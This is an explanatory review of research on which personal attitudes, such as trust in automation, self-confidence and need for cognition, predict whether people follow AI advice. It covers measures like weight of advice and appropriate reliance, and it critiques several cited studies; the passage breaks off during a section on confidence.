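# Which personal attitudes predict whether people follow AI advice, resist it, or want humans and AI to decide together

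## What it means to follow AI advice, and how researchers measure it

Researchers in psychology and human–computer interaction study reliance on AI advice, meaning what people do when an AI system recommends an answer but they make the final decision, as when a doctor reads a scan or a manager forecasts sales. People respond differently to the same advice, and researchers have tried to explain why using personal characteristics such as trust in machines, self-confidence, enjoyment of hard thinking and moral outlook. A characteristic that varies with the response is called a correlate, whether or not it causes the response. Which correlates researchers find depends a good deal on what they count as following advice.

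Suppose a woman guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 150 pounds. She then sees an algorithm's estimate of 163 pounds and can revise her guess. If she changes it to 163, she defers, adopting the AI's advice in place of her own judgement. Deferring can make her more accurate, as it does here, because the man weighed 164 pounds. If she stays at 150, she resists. If she settles on 155, she partly defers and partly resists.

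She might also want something the screen does not offer, such as an estimate that a trained person and the algorithm work out together. That would be a hybrid arrangement, meaning a decision or piece of advice to which both a human and an AI contribute. Her 155 is also a joint product in a loose sense, but it is weak evidence that she would choose a hybrid arrangement, because nobody gave her that choice.

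### The judge-advisor experiment

The photograph comes from *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), which uses a procedure psychologists call the judge-advisor system. The participant is the judge, who is responsible for the final answer, and the person or machine giving advice is the advisor. The judge first answers a question alone, often also rating how sure they are. After seeing the advice, the judge answers the same question again and can keep the first answer, adopt the advice or give a different answer altogether. Many experimenters pay for accuracy so that participants have a reason to use good advice, and many hand out their attitude questionnaires at the end.

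Experimenters isolate the effect of the source by keeping the advice the same and changing only the label. Logg and colleagues showed everyone the same estimate, 163 pounds, and told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from earlier participants. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm averaged 415 people's guesses. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, put a small icon of a person or a computer beside identical advice.

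Researchers can measure how much advice changes a person's answer only if the person answers once before seeing it. Someone who sees an algorithm's estimate of 163 straight away and writes down 163 may have followed the algorithm or may have thought so anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI at the right moments, and 20 of them collected a first answer before showing the advice. This makes the experiments somewhat less realistic, because a person who has just committed to a number may want to defend it, and plenty of software shows its suggestion before the user has formed a view.

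When the answer is a number, the usual outcome is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the judge moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, calculate the weight from the figures above as (155 − 150) / (163 − 150) = 5/13, or 0.38. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the judge adopted it fully.

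A weight of 0.38 is ordinary in this literature. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pools 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32 per cent of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37 per cent when it suggested neutral quality, and 48 per cent when it suggested high quality. The weight of advice measures how far someone moved, but not whether moving that far was wise. A judge who wants to be accurate should generally move halfway, a weight of 0.5, when the adviser is one randomly chosen person, but more than halfway when the advice is the average of 415 guesses and lies one pound from the truth.

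The ratio can also be extreme or undefined when the first estimate is close to the advice. If a judge starts at 160 and the advice is 163, ending at 165 gives a weight of 1.67, and ending at 155 gives −1.67. If the judge starts at 163, the weight is undefined because the denominator is zero. Researchers treat extreme values differently. Logg and colleagues cut them off at 0 and 1, so moving away from the advice counts the same as ignoring it. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, cut them off at −1 and 1. Vodrahalli and colleagues allow values from −5 to 5, to capture people who become more confident than the advice. Averages from studies with different cut-offs are therefore only roughly comparable.

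### People who ignore, adopt or compromise

An average weight of 0.4 can describe very different groups of ten people. All ten may have moved 40 per cent of the way towards the advice, six may have ignored it and four adopted it fully, or three may have ignored it, two adopted it fully and five moved 40 per cent of the way. Researchers looking for personal correlates have no differences to explain in the first group, but in the second they can ask what distinguished the four who adopted the advice from the six who ignored it.

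Real data look most like the mixed group. Himmelstein and Budescu re-analysed three sets of experiments and found that responses in each clustered at 0 (ignoring the advice), at 1 (adopting it fully) and in between. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues applied the same kind of analysis to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. But both people and studies varied widely, and in some studies people ignored the advice more often than they compromised.

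The analysis treats advice-taking as two steps. The judge first declines, adopts or compromises, and only those who compromise then decide how far to move. Each step can have its own predictors. When Himmelstein and Budescu applied the model to data from Logg and colleagues, the label "algorithm" made people more likely to adopt the advice outright. The greater weight people gave to algorithmic advice did not come from compromisers moving further. Using a different method, Vodrahalli and colleagues found a similar pattern among more than 1,100 online workers. The label affected how often people revised their answers, but those who did revise treated human and AI advice much alike. A personal attitude could likewise matter at one step but not the other, and readers cannot tell which from the average weight alone.

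### Switching, delegating, choosing and stating a preference

When the answer is yes or no, researchers count switches, the cases in which a person changes their first answer after seeing the advice. Some instead count agreement, the share of final answers that match the AI's, but this can mislead badly because it includes cases where the person already agreed with the AI. Küper and colleagues had 223 dermatologists each judge 24 images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, before and after seeing an AI's verdict. The doctor's final answer matched the AI's in 3,611 of the 5,352 decisions, or 67 per cent, but the doctor had changed their answer in only 221 of those.

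Delegation is a more complete form of deference because the person hands over the decision. In one experiment, Logg and colleagues asked participants to choose, before making any estimates, whether their own estimate or a statistical model's should determine their bonus. People who rejected the model may have had a low opinion of algorithms or a high opinion of themselves, so the experiment also included a second group who chose between the model and another participant.

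Researchers can also measure which adviser participants choose. In another experiment in the same paper, 39 of 52 people chose to see an algorithm's estimate rather than another participant's. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) examines the choice among several AI advisers whose recommendations and value-based reasons match the participant's own in different ways. This design suits personal and moral questions, which may have no correct answer to score participants against.

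Finally, researchers describe a situation and ask for a preference. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) asked students to imagine running a business that must assign a service, such as reading MRI scans or forecasting the weather, either to an algorithm that succeeds 70 per cent of the time or to human experts who succeed 60 per cent of the time. Students earned €4 if the service succeeded, so choosing the experts slightly lowered their expected earnings. In other scenario studies, participants have nothing at stake. They might imagine that they are patients and report whether they would follow a doctor or a computer. Such answers are easy to collect, but people may not use AI in the way they say they would.

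### Following good advice and refusing bad advice

Someone who accepts everything an AI proposes will look highly deferential on any of these outcomes. Appropriate reliance is a stricter standard: following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures of it, which they call relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance:

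relative AI reliance = correct switches to the AI / all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = correct refusals / all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

Both measures leave out cases where the AI agrees with the person's first answer, because an unchanged answer then does not show whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. Schemmer and colleagues ran an experiment in which participants had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Participants who received advice without an explanation switched to the AI's answer in about 30 per cent of the cases where they were wrong at first and the AI was right. They kept their own answer in about 72 per cent of the cases where they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

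The dermatologists leaned further the same way. These are the cases in which they and the AI started out apart:

| Doctor's first answer | AI's advice | Doctor's final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right (correct switch) | 139 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1,245 |
| Right | Wrong | Right (correct refusal) | 487 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 82 |

Relative AI reliance is 139 out of 1,384, or 10 per cent. Relative self-reliance is 487 out of 569, or 86 per cent.

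Different measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same people. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of their 22 studies used a simpler method that ignores the answer people gave before seeing the advice. It counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance, and every wrong final answer after right advice as under-reliance. By that method, the dermatologists over-relied in 56 per cent of the cases with wrong advice and under-relied in 30 per cent of the cases with right advice, which makes them look too credulous. But when their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they switched to a wrong answer in only 14 per cent of cases, and when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they stayed wrong in 90 per cent. These figures make them look stubborn, which seems the better reading because most of the supposed over-reliance consists of errors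 the doctors had made before they saw any advice.

The scoring may somewhat overstate how often doctors refused correct advice. The doctors answered on a slider from 0 (benign) to 100 (malignant), and Küper and colleagues scored answers near the middle as wrong. If the AI indicated 80 for a malignant lesion and a doctor moved from 50 to 60, the doctor had moved a third of the way toward the AI's answer but still counted as having refused correct advice.

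The two measures matter for studying personal differences because a general readiness to go along with machines should raise correct switches but lower correct refusals. Only something that helps people tell good advice from bad will raise both.

### Attitudes, beliefs, traits and demographics

Researchers compare these outcomes with four kinds of personal characteristics: attitudes, beliefs, traits and demographics. An attitude is an evaluation, such as trusting or disliking a system. Trust is easy to confuse with reliance, which is a behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues note that a customer may distrust a bank adviser and still conclude that following the advice is the best option. A belief is a view about how things are, and it can be true or false. Vodrahalli and colleagues measured beliefs by asking participants whether the AI or the average person would do better on the task; 80 per cent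 favoured humans for spotting sarcasm, and 67 per cent favoured the AI for dating paintings. A trait is a disposition that stays with a person across situations. Demographics, such as age, gender and education, are facts about a person that may stand in for attitudes, beliefs and experiences.

Four questionnaires recur in this literature. In each, respondents rate statements, usually by how much they agree with them, and researchers combine the ratings into a score.

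Trust in Automation questionnaires measure how willing people say they are to rely on automated systems. Some cover a single named system, such as the scale Küper and colleagues used, which includes the item "I believe in the system." Others cover technology in general, and the same study measured the propensity to trust technology with a scale that includes the item "Technology is reliable." Trust in one system can change within an hour of using it, whereas Küper and colleagues treat the general propensity as a fixed trait.

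The Perfect Automation Schema scale uses statements to measure two beliefs: that automated systems perform perfectly, and that a system is worthless once it makes a mistake. Someone who holds both beliefs might follow a machine closely until its first visible failure and then stop relying on it.

The General Attitudes towards AI scale is broader. Its positive half includes an item about the benefits that AI applications can bring, and its negative half includes one about AI being dangerous. The halves are scored separately because a person can agree with both items.

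Need for Cognition measures how much a person enjoys and seeks effortful thinking, whether or not machines are involved, with items such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems." Researchers include it because weighing advice takes effort, though it is not obvious in advance whether people who like to think would follow an AI more or less.

The timing of the questionnaire also matters. Küper and colleagues measured doctors' trust in the AI after the doctors had used it in the task. A correlation between trust and reliance may therefore mean that doctors who trusted the AI followed its advice, or that doctors who followed its advice later reported trusting it. This problem affects measures of general traits less.

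### How to read the size of an effect

Researchers in this field report most findings as a correlation coefficient, r, which ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear association. Squaring r gives the share of the variance (how much people differ) on one measure that goes along with differences on the other. An r of 0.16 therefore corresponds to about 2.6 per cent of the variance (0.16 × 0.16), and the rest is due to other factors, including chance.

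Suppose half of a sample has high trust and half low, half defers to the AI and half does not, and the correlation between trust and deferring is 0.16. Then 58 of every 100 high-trust people defer, compared with 42 of every 100 low-trust people. If 0.16 is instead the correlation between two continuous, bell-shaped scores, and a researcher then splits both at the median, the difference shrinks to about 55 versus 45. Both differences are far too small to predict what a given person will do, but they could matter across thousands of decisions.

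Small samples make these figures even less precise. Among the roughly 100 people who received advice under the algorithm label in the photograph experiment, those more comfortable with numbers gave it more weight (r = 0.21). The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.39, so the true relationship could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to stronger than most in this field.

When the outcome is a yes or no, such as whether someone delegates, researchers often report an odds ratio per standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average; when scores follow a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above average outscores about 84 per cent of people. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. An odds ratio of 1.5 per standard deviation of trust means that the odds of delegating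 are 1.5 times as high among people who score one standard deviation higher on trust. If the chance of delegating is 50 per cent at the lower score, it is 60 per cent at the higher one, but if it starts at 10 per cent, it rises only to about 14 per cent. Readers therefore need the starting rate to tell how much the chance of delegating differs. A ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio below 1 means that higher scorers delegate less.

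### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to give an algorithm's advice less weight than comparable advice from a human, and algorithm appreciation is the tendency to give it more. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the first term in 2015 to describe forecasters who often chose a human over a more accurate statistical algorithm, especially after seeing the algorithm err. Later writers broadened it to mean a general dislike of algorithms. Logg and colleagues, who coined the second term in 2019, object that participants in the 2015 experiments who had not watched the algorithm perform chose it more often than their own judgement. Filiz and colleagues use "aversion" more narrowly, only for people who know that the algorithm is better and refuse it anyway.

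Under any of these definitions, the terms describe averages. In the photograph experiment, people gave advice a mean weight of 0.45 when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when the same advice was labeled as coming from humans. The standard deviation within each group was more than twice this 0.15 gap, so many people who thought the advice came from other humans gave it more weight than many who thought it came from an algorithm. The two averages don't identify who those people were.

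## The view that trust in automation is the main predictor

Perhaps the most obvious reason two people respond differently to the same advice is that one of them trusts machines more. Researchers who hold this view think that people have a general readiness to trust automated systems, which a questionnaire can measure before they see any advice. It should influence how they respond to AI advice in any setting, whether they are choosing a route or diagnosing a patient. The higher people score, the more they should defer to the advice and the less they should resist it. According to Küper and colleagues, who ran the experiment with dermatologists, people bring a baseline of trust to any new system. This baseline raises or lowers their trust in that particular system, which affects how far they rely on its advice.

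The idea grew out of research on cockpits and control rooms, where operators had to decide when to leave an automatic control running and when to take over. In the 1990s, Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray had people run a simulated industrial plant and rate how much they trusted its automatic controls. The operators tended to use the controls they trusted and to take over by hand from those they distrusted. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of work on trust in autonomous systems, reports that pilots were more inclined than students to use automation, and that whether people used it depended heavily on their individual traits.

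*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) describes a common division of trust into dispositional trust, which a person brings to any machine, situational trust, which depends on the circumstances, and learned trust, which comes from experience with one system. The view that trust is the main predictor holds only if dispositional trust affects whether people follow AI advice. Muir and Moray's operators trusted a control mainly because it seemed competent, which is learned trust. Their results show that people use machines more when they have come to trust them, but not that people who generally trust machines rely more on the same machine than wary people do.

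### A survey of 610 people in Italy

Milella and Cabitza (2026), in *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, looked for differences between people across a wide range of decisions. They use "algority" to mean a person's tendency to treat an algorithm as an epistemic authority when they might otherwise defer to a human expert. An epistemic authority is a source whose statements people take as good reason to believe something. For example, a driver who takes a turning simply because the navigation system recommends it is treating the system as an epistemic authority.

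Respondents first rated statements from three existing questionnaires. Five statements, such as "Automated systems generally work well," measured trust in automation. Nine came from the Perfect Automation Schema scale, including "Automated systems have 100% perfect performance." Six measured attitudes toward authority and tradition, including the claim that all children need to learn respect for authority.

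Nine questions about AI followed. Three were about general opinions: whether an AI makes more or fewer errors than renowned experts, whether an AI that consistently beat the average expert at a high-risk task should replace the expert or only assist, and whether algorithms should replace human judgement wherever possible.

Three more questions were about predictions and everyday advice. In one, a dating app calculates a 98.5 per cent affinity with a potential partner, and the respondent estimates the chance of a long and rewarding relationship. In another, a computer program gives a 97.8 per cent probability that a job is perfect for the respondent. In the third, the respondent is driving to a friend's house and chooses between the friend's directions and the navigation system's.

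The last three asked who should make a decision about the respondent, and these allowed the answer "both":

- **Criminal trial.** The respondent is falsely accused of a crime and can choose a judge, a popular jury, a panel of judges, an AI that calculates the probability of guilt, or a jury or panel that includes or uses such an AI.
- **Job interview.** The choices are a person, a committee, an AI, or a person or committee supported by an AI.
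- **Mortgage application.** The choices are a human expert, a committee, an AI, or a committee with an AI among its members.

Milella and Cabitza correlated each answer with each attitude. They also split respondents into higher-trust and lower-trust groups and tested whether the groups answered differently. Such a difference is usually called statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

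| Question | Correlation with trust | Correlation with belief in flawless automation | Higher-trust against lower-trust group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's errors compared with experts' | 0.22 | 0.16 | p < 0.001 |
| Replacing experts at a high-risk task | 0.26 | 0.22 | p = 0.09 |
| Replacing human judgement wherever possible | none reported | none reported | p < 0.001 |
| Dating app | 0.15 | 0.14 | p = 0.002 |
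| Job match | none reported | none reported | p = 0.16 |
| Navigation | 0.16 | 0.12 | p = 0.009 |
| Criminal trial | 0.18 | none reported | p = 0.002 |
| Job interview | none reported | none reported | p = 0.03 |
| Mortgage | 0.16 | 0.13 (not significant) | p = 0.11 |

Attitude to authority correlated significantly with only one answer. People who cared more about authority were slightly less willing to let an AI judge them in the criminal trial (r = −0.11).

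These results give the view some support. Trust correlated about as strongly with answers about driving directions as with answers about a criminal trial, as we would expect if people have a general readiness to rely on automation. But the correlations are small. The two largest, 0.22 and 0.26, are with general opinions about AI, and agreeing that automated systems generally work well comes close to answering the question about errors. For the choices about navigation, the trial and the mortgage, the correlations range from 0.16 to 0.18. At that size, only about 55 of every 100 people with above-average trust would also be more willing than average to use the AI.

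### Who wanted a human and an AI to decide together

For the trial, interview and mortgage questions, Milella and Cabitza also grouped respondents by whether they chose humans alone, an AI alone, or a hybrid arrangement, and compared the groups' attitudes.

Trust in automation differed among the groups in the criminal trial (p = 0.0008). In follow-up comparisons, the only significant difference was that people who wanted judges or jurors to work with an AI trusted automation more than people who wanted humans alone (p = 0.0016 after correction for multiple comparisons). Group membership accounted for roughly 2 per cent of the variance in trust (eta squared = 0.023). The groups did not differ significantly in trust for the job interview (p = 0.28) or the mortgage (p = 0.06).

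The evidence for the other two attitudes was weaker. Belief in flawless automation differed across the interview groups (p = 0.04) and attitude to authority differed across the trial groups (p = 0.02), but in both cases there was no significant difference between any two groups in follow-up comparisons.

Milella and Cabitza found that trust differed between people who would allow an AI in the courtroom and people who would keep it out, but their comparisons did not show a difference between people who wanted the AI to assist and people who wanted it to decide. If few respondents chose the AI alone, the test had little chance of detecting such a difference, and the paper does not give group sizes. The result is therefore narrower than their inference that trust is crucial in deciding between full dependence on AI, a hybrid arrangement and human judgement alone.

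### How far the survey can carry the view

Some of the paper's claims go beyond its analysis. According to the abstract, moral attitudes "moderated" deference in ethically sensitive contexts. Moderation means that one characteristic changes how strongly another is related to the outcome. For example, trust might predict choosing the AI among people who care little about authority but not among those who care a lot. Testing for moderation requires analysing both attitudes together, including their interaction. Milella and Cabitza analysed each attitude separately and list a joint analysis as future work.

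Only one of the nine correlations between attitude to authority and the answers about AI was significant, and it was weak. If there were no real relationship, nine independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about 37 per cent of the time.

The abstract also lists job-matching as a scenario in which trust in automation and the belief that it is flawless were associated with deference. But the group tests found no significant difference in that scenario for either attitude.

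Willingness to replace experts had the largest correlations in the survey, 0.26 with trust and 0.22 with belief in flawless automation, yet the group tests showed no significant difference (p = 0.09 and p = 0.94). The most likely explanation for this contradiction is a labelling error, because the group tests did show clear differences on the neighbouring question, about replacing human judgement wherever possible, and the two large correlations would fit that question well. Milella and Cabitza rely on the group tests and conclude that neither attitude played a significant part in willingness to replace experts, apart from a weak effect of trust.

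The mortgage results have a different problem, which is that far fewer people seem to have answered that question. A correlation of 0.13 was not significant for mortgages, although 0.12 was significant for navigation.

The paper reports 72 main tests: 27 correlations, 36 comparisons of two groups (including nine by gender) and nine comparisons of three groups. It corrects only the follow-up comparisons for multiple testing, so three or four of the 72 would come out significant by chance even if no attitude mattered. This is a good reason to doubt the isolated results for authority. The results for trust are harder to dismiss, because differences by trust were significant on six of nine questions, five of them with p below 0.01.

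The sample also limits the findings. Milella and Cabitza began with students on computer science courses at the University of Milano-Bicocca and reached others by snowball sampling, in which respondents pass the questionnaire on to people they know. More than 60 per cent were under 26, although 39 per cent said they were not students. They answered between November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and January 2024, so many probably had a much less capable technology in mind than people do now. This may have affected their responses, since one of the options was that AI "can't make these decisions yet."

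Milella and Cabitza also shortened two of the scales, using five of the 19 statements in the trust questionnaire and six of the 32 in the moral one. Answers to the six moral statements were only moderately consistent with one another (a reliability of 0.64, where 0.7 is the usual minimum), which may have weakened the correlations with attitude to authority. Two of the five trust statements were "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system," but nobody in the survey had used a system, so respondents had to decide what "the system" was.

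And every choice was hypothetical. Nobody stood trial or received a piece of advice, so the survey measures stated preferences, not deference itself.

Milella and Cabitza call trust a "fundamental" factor, but also write that the differences between higher-trust and lower-trust respondents are too small to suggest a meaningful change in whether people delegate decisions to AI in practice. These statements can both be true if trust was the best of three weak predictors. The survey did not measure respondents' confidence in their own judgement or their knowledge of AI, so it cannot show that trust is the main predictor.

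### Belief that automation does not err

In the survey, the Perfect Automation Schema was a somewhat weaker predictor than trust, even though it concerns the machine's errors directly. Wherever both correlations are reported, the one with belief in flawless automation is smaller. In the group tests, the choice between the navigation system and the friend differed significantly between people with more and less trust, but not between people with more and less faith in automation (p = 0.14).

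The survey only partly tested the schema. Six of the nine statements measure high expectations and three measure all-or-nothing thinking, such as "If an automated system makes a mistake, then it is completely useless." Milella and Cabitza combined all nine into one score, but the two beliefs should have the same effect only while the machine appears to work. After a visible error, high expectations might keep a person using it, while all-or-nothing thinking should make the person stop. No respondent saw a machine fail, so the survey could not detect the change in behaviour that makes the schema interesting. Milella and Cabitza also did not check whether the schema predicts anything after accounting for trust. People who think machines are perfect presumably also trust them, so the two scales may largely measure the same thing.

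### Trust and the use of real advice

Experiments in which people receive advice and act on it provide a better test. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found one of the stronger relationships in *Show me the evidence*. They gave 208 online workers eight claims to check, such as whether all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. For each claim, participants saw an AI's verdict and how certain the AI was, and they could open two documents the verdict was based on. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. The AI was right about four claims and wrong about four.

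Participants who reported more trust in the AI used its verdicts more often (r = 0.425). This corresponds to about 18 per cent of the variance, more than twice the share for any correlation in the Italian survey. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reprints the study with the same figures, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

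The figure of 0.425 may overstate how well trust predicts behaviour. Participants rated their trust after checking all eight claims, so their answers, like the dermatologists', may partly reflect what they had just done. The scale also included statements such as "I would not hesitate to use the information the AI system supplied to me," which nearly describes the behaviour the scale was supposed to predict. Sun accepts this point and renames the measure "subjective reliance" in the thesis.

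The paper also appears to misreport the correlations between trust and agreement within its three groups of participants, which saw different kinds of explanation. The printed correlations are all negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35), but the correlation for all participants combined is positive (0.425). The groups had nearly the same average trust and used the AI about equally often, so combining them could not have reversed the sign. The negative figures are probably the group correlations between trust and use of the documents. The overall correlation between those two was −0.29, which is exactly the average of the three figures.

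The relationship was weaker among the 223 dermatologists, with trust in the AI explaining 5.8 per cent of the variance in the weight of advice, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.24. Küper and colleagues also report that trust explained 24.1 per cent of the variance in correct switches and 21 per cent in correct refusals, but their test statistics imply about 5.9 and 4.4 per cent. The larger numbers look like correlations of 0.24 and 0.21 reported as percentages by mistake.

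Trust still did better than most other characteristics in that study. Doctors' liking for technology, their sense of control over it and their need for cognition showed no detectable relationship with trust or reliance. Doctors with longer medical experience tended to show less trust and less reliance. Liking for technology and a sense of control over it did matter in an earlier experiment by Küper and Krämer, in which laypeople assigned paintings to art periods. A person's general attitude to machines may therefore have less influence when they have expertise in the task.

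Küper and colleagues planned to analyse all the characteristics in one model, but the model fitted the data poorly, so they tested each characteristic separately. Their results therefore do not show how much the characteristics overlap.

Experiments also suggest that only some kinds of trust predict reliance on AI. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants made an approve-or-reject decision before and after talking with a conversational AI. After adjustment for their first decision, trust in the AI's competence was the only dimension of trust in the study that predicted reliance. Its standardised coefficient, which can be read roughly like a correlation, was 0.21.

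People can also rely on an AI they don't trust much. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they had little trust in AI, citing its hallucinations, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics. They still relied on it heavily because it had social advantages over asking a human expert.

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) is the closest thing to a meta-analysis, though it reviews automation in general rather than AI advice. Patton and Wickens found that the average correlation across people between trusting automation and depending on it was "quite low". In experiments that varied how reliable the automation was, greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised actual use. Compared with that average correlation, the 0.425 from the fact-checking study looks unusually high.

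### From general readiness to a particular decision

The evidence is even weaker for the view's other claim, that the readiness is general. Among the dermatologists, general propensity to trust technology was related to reliance only through trust in the AI they had just used. A doctor who scored one point higher on the five-point propensity scale gave the advice about 0.024 more weight through that trust. If the doctor and the AI were 50 points apart on the slider for a lesion, the doctor's answer would move just over one point further toward the AI's.

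*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) reports a similar pattern for financial advice. General trust in AI predicted how much people intended to rely on the advice (a standardised coefficient of 0.23), but the coefficient fell to 0.05 once the analysis included their judgements of the specific advice. This drop is to be expected on this view if general trust affects how people judge each system. It also means that a general questionnaire adds little once researchers know what people think of the specific advice.

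Trust also depends on people's experience with the automation, not only on their general readiness to trust it. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), people completed 40 trials with an automated aid. Both their initial propensity to trust and the aid's actual reliability predicted how much they trusted it at the end, but the statistical evidence was stronger for reliability.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, cite earlier studies in which people's propensity to trust did not predict their reliance on AI. In their own study, they measured trust as something that changes from one decision to the next. After each of 30 questions, participants saw the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers checked whether each rating predicted what the participant did on the next question. Because the rating came before the decision, it could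 not simply describe that decision, which is an advantage over the studies that asked about trust at the end.

Across three experiments, trust had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.95 with how often people switched to the AI's answer after first disagreeing with it. These figures are not comparable with the 0.24 for dermatologists, because Srinivasan and Thomason pooled all the decisions that people made at each level of trust and correlated the averages, which removes most of the variation between individual people and decisions. The pooled decisions also combine differences in trust between people with increases in the same person's trust after the AI has been right. Only the differences between people would support the idea of a stable readiness.

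### Trust raises reliance on right and wrong advice alike

Trust would be more useful if trusting people were also better at recognising good advice. John Lee and Katrina See suggested in 2004 that people with a high propensity to trust also better understand when to rely on automation. If so, people who trust more should be more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it is right and to refuse it when it is wrong.

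With each additional point of trust on the five-point scale, however, the dermatologists corrected their own errors about 5 percentage points more often when the AI was right. They also kept their own correct answers about 7 percentage points less often when the AI was wrong. Their general propensity to trust technology was related to both outcomes in the same way, again through trust in the particular system.

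Srinivasan and Thomason found larger differences when 20 medical doctors diagnosed patients from a list of symptoms. When the doctors had initially disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26 per cent of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8 per cent if it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 per cent otherwise.

*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* reports a related result from 295 people who judged whether faces were real or AI-generated. They received guidance that was correct only half the time and was labelled as coming from either humans or an AI. People with more positive attitudes towards AI were worse at distinguishing real faces from AI-generated ones when the guidance was labelled as coming from an AI, but not when it was labelled as coming from humans.

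Part of the reason may be that people who trust an AI check it less. In the fact-checking study, participants with more trust reported using the documents behind the verdict less often (r = −0.29) and the AI's own explanation more often (r = 0.26). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." Participants agreed with the AI in 50 per cent of cases where they said they had used the documents, and in 64 per cent of cases where they had not. But participants chose whether to check, so the causation could run the other way, and people may have turned to the documents because the verdict looked wrong.

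Trust therefore predicts whether people follow the AI, but whether following it helps them depends on how often it is right when they are wrong. The dermatologists' AI was right about 19 of 24 lesions. It disagreed with the doctors' wrong first answers 1,384 times and with their right ones 569 times. If every doctor had trusted it one point more, and if trust caused the difference in behaviour, they would have corrected about 70 more errors and abandoned about 40 more right answers, a net gain of about 30 correct answers in 5,352. With an AI that was wrong more often, the same increase in trust would have made the doctors less accurate.

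## Confidence in oneself compared with confidence in the AI

According to the relative-confidence view, people who disagree with an AI compare how likely they think they are to be right with how likely they think the AI is to be right, and follow whichever seems more likely. Two people who trust the AI equally may therefore respond differently to its advice because they rate their own ability differently. On this view, the difference between the two estimates for a given task predicts whether someone defers, and a general tendency to trust machines matters only if it changes one of those estimates.

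This view also comes from research on industrial control. In 1994 John Lee and Neville Moray found that operators of a simulated plant tended to use automatic control when they trusted it more than their own manual control.

### The decision rule

Suppose Anna and Ben each read a patient's test results and conclude that the patient does not have heart disease, but an AI concludes that the patient does. Anna and Ben both believe the AI is right for 75 per cent of such patients. Anna thinks she is right for 60 per cent of them, and Ben thinks he is right for 85 per cent. If they follow the rule, Anna switches to the AI's answer and Ben keeps his own, even though they would give the same answers to a questionnaire about trust in the AI.

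They can also work out how sure to be. When a person and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Let s be the person's chance of being right and a the AI's. If they make their mistakes independently, then

chance that the AI is right, given the disagreement = a(1 − s) / [a(1 − s) + s(1 − a)]

For Anna this is 0.30 / 0.45, or 67 per cent. For Ben it is 0.1125 / 0.325, or 35 per cent. The result is above 50 per cent whenever a is larger than s, so a person can pick the better answer by comparing the two chances, as long as both beliefs are accurate.

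When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way toward the advice, and they can use the same comparison to decide how far. If the errors are independent and neither source tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight of advice is the person's typical error squared, divided by the sum of both squared errors. Someone who expects to misjudge a man's weight by 20 pounds, and expects the algorithm to miss by 10, should move 400 / 500, or 80 per cent, of the way. If they also expected to miss by 10 pounds themselves, they should move halfway.

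Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, asked 61 British consultant cardiologists how confident they would have to be in a diagnosis to disregard an AI that contradicted it. The answers averaged between 65 and 69 per cent. Cardiologists with more confidence in AI tools gave higher figures, by about 8 points for each step on a five-point scale. This is what we would expect if doctors compare their confidence in themselves with their confidence in the AI, because the better the AI seems, the surer they need to be to overrule it. The paper nevertheless calls the result paradoxical. The cardiologists also said they could order more tests or ask a colleague, which this comparison leaves out.

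### Asking for advice and using it

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 people in the United States to plan a team-building retreat, an office recruitment event, a camping trip and a dinner party. Before planning each event, participants rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were in their own planning and in generative AI. They could then press a button to see advice that GPT-4 had written beforehand, the same for everyone, and use as much of it as they liked. The most complete plan for each event earned a $10 bonus.

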